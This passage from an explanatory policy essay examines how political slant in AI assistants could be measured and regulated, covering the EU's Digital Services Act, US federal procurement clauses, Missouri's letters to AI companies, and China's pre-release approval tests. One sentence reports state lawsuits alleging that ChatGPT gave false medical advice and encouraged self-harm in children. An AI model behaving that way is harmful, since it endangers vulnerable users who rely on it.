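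The researchers next tested X's prompt itself, which addresses much of the objection that the pro-life posts may simply have been easier to support. They removed the prompt's four guidelines on what makes a good explanation one at a time, while keeping the posts the same. Asking for "only context" and backstory made the claims more neutral, and asking for scientific studies made them less neutral. Only the guideline asking for "truthful and based insights" significantly increased both biases, and it added 0.20 to the support bias, most of the total.

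This is about as good as an outsider's evidence of a cause gets. It identifies a sentence that X could easily delete. It doesn't show that readers changed their minds. The researchers also tested a reconstruction rather than X's own button, so X could reply that the live feature behaves differently. A human check of GPT-5.4's sorting would strengthen the evidence.

The method works only when the slant comes from a written instruction. If Grok's lean had come from training data, there would have been no instruction to remove. To test for that kind of cause, the company could train two versions of a model, with and without a suspect batch of articles or a particular group of raters, and compare them. This is expensive for the company and usually impossible for anyone else.

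### Forty thousand people per group

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an assistant's slant on nuclear power changes opinions. Half of a large sample uses the slanted assistant, half uses a corrected one, and everyone later rates their support for nuclear power from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and the slant's true effect on the average rating is half a point.

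Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (the test's *power*) and no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. These conventions supply the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 0.5² = 39,200

The experiment therefore needs about 78,000 people in total, slightly more than took part in all of Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments. Halving the average effect quadruples the number of people needed. If only half the participants ever asked about energy, and the others were unaffected, the average effect would fall to a quarter of a point and each group would need about 157,000 people.

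If researchers also ask for opinions at the start, and those answers correlate at 0.8 with opinions at the end, the required sample falls to about 14,000 people per group. But a year-long study loses participants, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. The slant could also change during the study if the company updates the model.

Measuring the answers is far easier. Under the same conventions, telling a 60 percent lean from an even split takes about 200 answers, and a 55 percent lean takes about 780. The answers have to come from many different requests, because asking one question 200 times shows only how the assistant handles that question.

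The DSA's risk duty covers foreseeable effects, so the Commission might need such an experiment only if a company had measured its assistant's slant and judged it harmless. In other cases, the company's own records would usually be better evidence than an opinion survey.

### What auditors and researchers could see

Article 37 of the DSA gives independent auditors access that outsiders don't have. The company must let its auditor see all relevant data and premises and must answer the auditor's questions. An auditor of ChatGPT could ask for old system prompts, the instructions given to raters and the results of unpublished tests. It could also rerun OpenAI's political-bias test, adding the order of facts as a measure, and check the published figures.

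The auditor judges whether the company met its legal duties, though, and those duties set no baseline. If OpenAI chose equal approval as its standard and tested for it properly, an auditor who preferred equal space would have little ground for a negative opinion. OpenAI also picks and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to avoid a fight over definitions.

Article 40 lets regulators require a company to explain how its algorithmic systems work and how it tests them. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and the company's response to them. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. OpenAI's EU establishment is in Ireland, so requests for ChatGPT data would go through the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

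A researcher studying answers about nuclear power wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations, because OpenAI could count, for each language and model version, how many answers mentioned energy and how many opened with benefits. OpenAI might also have results from experiments that gave different model versions to random groups of users. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and OpenAI might well do so if asked for training data.

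Article 40(12) is open to more researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, and does not require the full vetting, but it covers only publicly accessible data. A social network can have millions of public posts, but most of what ChatGPT writes is in private chats, so the provision may yield little beyond shared conversations and published custom GPTs.

Early experience with Article 40 isn't encouraging. PPC Land (2026) reports that Germany's coordinator had received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and that applicants withdrew six of them. Eight applications are too few to support firm conclusions about the system, and the figures predate ChatGPT's designation.

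Without company data, researchers have to write their own prompts. Stanusch and colleagues say such testing is difficult because chatbots answer the same question differently each time, companies rarely offer research access for automated testing, and building a private system to send thousands of prompts is costly. For manual tests, they advise using a clean browser, a private window and, where possible, no login. These steps make results easier to compare, but they also remove the memory and history that shape answers for regular users.

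Personalisation could hide a slant completely. If an assistant has information that one user is conservative and another is progressive, it may shift its answers, as the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment did. A tester with an empty account would see neither version. Researchers could create accounts with invented histories, but they would have to guess which histories matter. An auditor working inside the company could instead compare the answers given to real groups of users without seeing any names.

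Model updates make auditing harder. Mythos 5.1 improved on its predecessor, so a finding about the old model would no longer describe the new one. Anthropic also warns that earlier models' scores differ from those in previous system cards because of routine changes to the evaluations. A regulator would want companies to keep old models, prompts and tests for several years, because an ordinary product release could otherwise erase the evidence of a slant.

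### The enforcement record

PPC Land's account of the Commission's record lists three fines imposed under the DSA by the end of August 2026. None was based even partly on civic discourse.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its advertising archive, its paid blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and obstacles facing researchers who wanted public data. None of these breaches concerned political influence. The Commission could prove them all by examining the service and its rules, without measuring a systemic risk or showing that anyone had changed their mind.

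The €200 million fine for the online marketplace Temu in May 2026 is a better precedent for slant, because it was for a poor assessment of the risks from illegal products. In its preliminary findings, the Commission had criticised Temu for relying on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. The Commission had also used mystery shoppers, who found products such as unsafe baby toys.

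The Commission could send test questions to ChatGPT in much the same way. The Temu decision would be a useful guide if OpenAI's assessment relied on published research about language models in general rather than tests of ChatGPT's answers in the EU. But the analogy fails when the Commission has to judge those answers, because a baby toy either meets a safety standard or doesn't, and no such standard exists for an answer about reactors.

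The Commission fined AliExpress, another marketplace, €550 million in July 2026. Its earlier preliminary findings against AliExpress had also concerned illegal products. The DSA's risk duty can therefore lead to large fines, but its clearest uses so far involve the category of systemic risk that requires illegal content.

Two open cases could change that. The Romanian election case against TikTok directly concerns civic discourse, though it is about hidden manipulation by outsiders. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. Child safety concerns prompted it, so it is unlikely to settle anything about abortion posts, but it may show how the Commission assesses an AI feature that writes its own text.

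The courts have said little about what a good risk assessment contains. The EU's General Court rejected Zalando's and Amazon's challenges to their designations in 2025. In Amazon's case, it accepted that legislators could treat services with more than 45 million users as a source of risks to society, even when the service is a shop. That helps the Commission defend the duty to assess risks. The court did not have to decide in either case whether a particular assessment was diligent or a particular risk serious enough, which would be the main questions in a case about slant.

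Enforcement is also slow. Temu's case took 19 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine, in line with Verfassungsblog's estimate for a typical investigation. The DSA sets no deadline.

American pressure may make the Commission more cautious, but the evidence is mixed. The US government treats the DSA as censorship and imposed visa restrictions over it in December 2025. The Commission still opened the Grok investigation a month later and issued preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026. But the two largest fines went to marketplaces with Chinese owners, and X's fine makes up less than 14 percent of the €870 million total. This could reflect reluctance to confront Washington, or it could just mean that it is easier to prove a product is dangerous than to prove harm to public debate. A case over lawful political answers from an American assistant would be hard to prove and certain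 to anger the US government, so it seems an unlikely choice for the Commission's first decision on civic discourse.

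## What happened when governments regulated slant directly

The US government, Missouri and China have all tried more directly than the DSA to control how AI models handle political subjects. The American attempts ran into trouble over what neutrality means, and nobody seems to have shown that they changed a model's answers. China's rules, which don't require neutrality, probably did change answers.

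### Washington as a customer

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires that it not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

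DEI is the order's only example of a dogma. The order's description of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which few people would defend. But it also includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which many scholars consider legitimate subjects of research. An agency that applied this description literally would be taking a side. Trump made the target plainer at the signing when he said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

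The best defence of the order is that the government is only choosing what to buy. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, and a department that uses an assistant to answer citizens' questions has good reason to want a nonpartisan one. The order also lets a company satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so a company could keep a deliberate lean towards nuclear power if it documented the lean. An accidental lean probably wouldn't breach the principle, because the wording is about manipulation and intentional judgements.

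The White House budget office turned the order into instructions that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated both principles without mentioning DEI and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask every vendor for a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. For some uses they can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics.

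These requirements should be material terms of each contract, so that an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays to remove the system. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

### One agency's clause and another's three attempts

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a purchasing instruction issued in May, sets a stricter definition than the order. An AI system must not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." This wording doesn't require intent, so it could cover the nuclear-power example. If the department's staff asked about electricity prices and the assistant put the benefits of reactors first in six answers out of ten, that might well count as systematically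 favouring a viewpoint.

The contractor has to test for such bias, with paired prompts where feasible. If the department finds a material breach, it gives the contractor written notice and time to correct it. The department can then withhold payment, suspend functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation, or terminate the contract.

But the clause sets no baseline for judging slant, and the department is awkwardly placed to judge slant on nuclear power because its own policy is to expand it. Its officials would probably notice a slant against reactors sooner than one in favour. The clause also does not cover the management contracts under which universities and companies run most of the department's laboratories.

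The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, needed three attempts. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, required "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality and named DEI as a dogma. It also let the government test a model at any time with its own questions, which it didn't have to show the contractor.

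In June the agency dropped the reference to DEI but made the duty stricter, requiring contractors to "ensure" neutrality (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The government would have to reveal its test questions only if it penalised a contractor for bias. The June draft also added protections, including written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

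More than 75 comments followed. Many of the objections from Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft concerned responsibility for other companies' models, and Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the rule. A coalition of contractors argued that companies that only resell or operate a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

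The agency largely gave way. The final clause, described in Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), no longer bans partisan or ideological judgements but requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts or analysis. The contractor must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

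The agency softened the definition of neutrality but kept much of its discretion. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term that could mean almost anything. It can also suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem.

Critics of the earlier drafts were mostly relieved. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" about the near-disappearance of "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, agreed that the government should evaluate models for bias but worried that officials could label content they disliked "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less opportunity for "political weaponization",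 though an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

No agency appears to have published test results or ended a contract over slant. OpenAI and Anthropic both released political-bias tests within four months of the order. The order may have encouraged them, but both companies had already been working on the problem, so the timing is weak evidence that it did.

### Missouri's letters

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, used consumer-protection law against chatbot answers he disliked, sending demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. The letters concerned a prompt that asked chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents by their records on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Trump last, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Kelley Drye's *State AGs,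 and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* adds that the letters mention six chatbots, one of which refused to answer. Microsoft received a letter even though the office didn't list Copilot among the chatbots that ranked Trump last.

Bailey argued that the companies advertise neutral products but supply biased ones, which is a respectable consumer-law argument if a company promises neutrality. He wanted to know whether the companies had trained their models to treat political viewpoints differently, and demanded all internal records on how they select, curate or censor inputs.

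The case is much weaker because the assistants were asked for a ranking that facts alone can't settle. Bailey cited the relocation of the American embassy to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords as objective evidence for Trump, but someone else could give more weight to the president's rhetoric or associates. A single answer also can't show a pattern, and the office's announcement mentions no test of whether the assistants treated other presidents unfairly on other subjects.

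Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* compares the letters with subpoenas that Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, had sent to 16 technology companies. Jordan wanted to know whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products. Bailey's complaint implied that companies hadn't restricted their models enough. Bailey could reply that asking a company to correct a false answer isn't censorship, but that reply works only if the ranking is false.

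The dispute seems to have ended without a lawsuit, settlement or published finding, and Bailey left for the FBI that September. His successor, Catherine Hanaway, emphasised protecting children, compensating defrauded consumers and working with the police when she reviewed the office's work in 2025 (Missouri Attorney General, 2025).

Consumer law can still seriously threaten AI companies when the harm is more concrete. In October 2026 the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia announced lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer-fraud laws, as Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. The allegations concern children, false medical advice and encouragement of self-harm. A court can determine what happened to a particular child far more easily than whether a ranking of presidents was fair.

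### State laws as compelled deception

On 11 December 2025, the date of the budget office's memo, Trump signed another order, this one targeting state AI laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement within 90 days explaining when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides a state law that requires changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

The order's main example was Colorado's AI Act. The argument is that a company might comply by making its model give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently, in which case the state would have required it to deceive its customers. This would be a fair complaint if a law did make a model misstate facts. But deception usually depends on what customers believe they are getting, and a company could tell them that it had adjusted the results.

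The theory also assumes that the answers a model gave before the state intervened were the truthful ones, but those answers already reflected training data, raters' tastes and the company's instructions. In the nuclear-power example, every sentence is true, so a state law requiring a more balanced order of facts would arguably alter truthful outputs, even though the reordered answers would be just as true. On that reading, the theory would block any state's attempt to reduce cumulative slant.

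The FTC missed its deadline by almost four months. On 1 July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed statement about AI systems that answer questions. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the statement as concerning political bias. If the final version treats undisclosed bias as deception, the FTC will face the same problem Missouri did, of what to measure bias against. A policy statement also doesn't bind courts or states. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* predicts that states will challenge the December order itself. The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, which may test the federal position before the FTC does.

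### China's approval before release

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to "uphold the core socialist values". These are twelve official values, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom, as interpreted by the Communist Party. The measures also forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the country's image. They directly control the values an answer expresses, and they apply to opinions and true statements that would be lawful in most democracies.

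A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document from 2024 sets out how a company should test its model:

- It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
- It needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled.
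- It needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of those sampled.

Because of the last test, a company can't pass simply by blocking political questions. Officials also run their own tests. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials had put batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies, and that some companies needed months of adjustments to pass.

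Chinese officials defend the measures as a balance between developing the technology and keeping society secure. The rules include some ordinary safeguards, such as duties to prevent discrimination and improve accuracy, and they exempt research and internal tools. Critics say the same system stops people from learning about the government's failures. A censor would probably not care about the order of facts in an answer about nuclear power and electricity bills, but might care about an answer describing an official cover-up of a reactor accident.

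Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from inside and outside the country. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused very few. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Censored Chinese training data could explain part of the gap, but the gap remained when the questions were in English. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre belongs to a rival government, which may have biased its choice of narratives.

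Neither comparison isolates the law's effect, because nobody tested the same model with and without the rules. Still, the companies face an approval test on these subjects, and their models differ from foreign ones in the direction that would help them pass.

### The cases compared

| Case | Legal tool | Definition of neutrality | Evidence of changed answers | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US procurement | Contract terms | First nonpartisanship, with DEI as the example of a dogma; in GSA's final clause, mainly accuracy and objectivity | None published | Contractors can contest a termination before a contract board or court |
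| Missouri | Investigation under consumer law | The companies' own claims to be neutral | None published | Companies can challenge a demand in court |
| Federal action against state rules | Proposed FTC policy and litigation | A model's unaltered answers count as truthful | None published | States and companies can sue |
| China | Assessment and registration before release | None; answers must uphold official values | Chinese models refuse more and make more errors on Chinese politics | Formal review exists, but the courts answer to the Party |

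American companies can appeal, and courts can stop an investigation that punishes speech. In May 2025, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from Media Matters, a group critical of X. But appealing is expensive, and a company that depends on federal contracts may prefer to adjust its model quietly. The executive order also gives users no rights they could enforce.

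### Lessons for a risk-assessment duty

Neither the DSA's risk duty nor GSA's final clause specifies a preferred viewpoint, but an official's preferences can still enter through the choice of test questions. If the Commission tested OpenAI's answers on energy with its own questions and then rejected the company's mitigation, it would have much the same discretion as GSA.

The Commission has to exercise that discretion more openly. Before it fines a company, it must disclose its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. EU judges can then cancel or reduce the fine. These protections don't help a company that changes its answers after an informal conversation. They would work better if the Commission announced its test questions and baselines in advance. Missouri's letters also suggest that, as a minimum standard of evidence, no case should rest on one answer that offended somebody.

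Washington's best defence is that an AI company can decline to sell to federal agencies, and that the agencies' contract clauses govern only what it supplies to them. The Commission can't use this defence, because a company can avoid the DSA only by leaving the EU or staying small there, and the DSA duty concerns answers to the general public.

China is a poor guide to where the EU's duty will lead, because the DSA doesn't require approval before release or list forbidden opinions. But if the Commission ever barred companies from putting either side first in more than 55 percent of answers, the easiest way to comply might be to refuse questions about reactors. Chinese regulators anticipated this problem in their tests and capped refusals, and a European numerical target would need a similar cap.

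A company may also have to satisfy two governments at once. Under Vought's memo, agencies can ask vendors about any change made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. Suppose OpenAI found in its DSA assessment that its model leaned towards nuclear power, and retrained it to remove the lean. An American agency could ask about that change, test the new model and conclude that it now leaned against nuclear power. Both governments could be applying their tests honestly but using different baselines.
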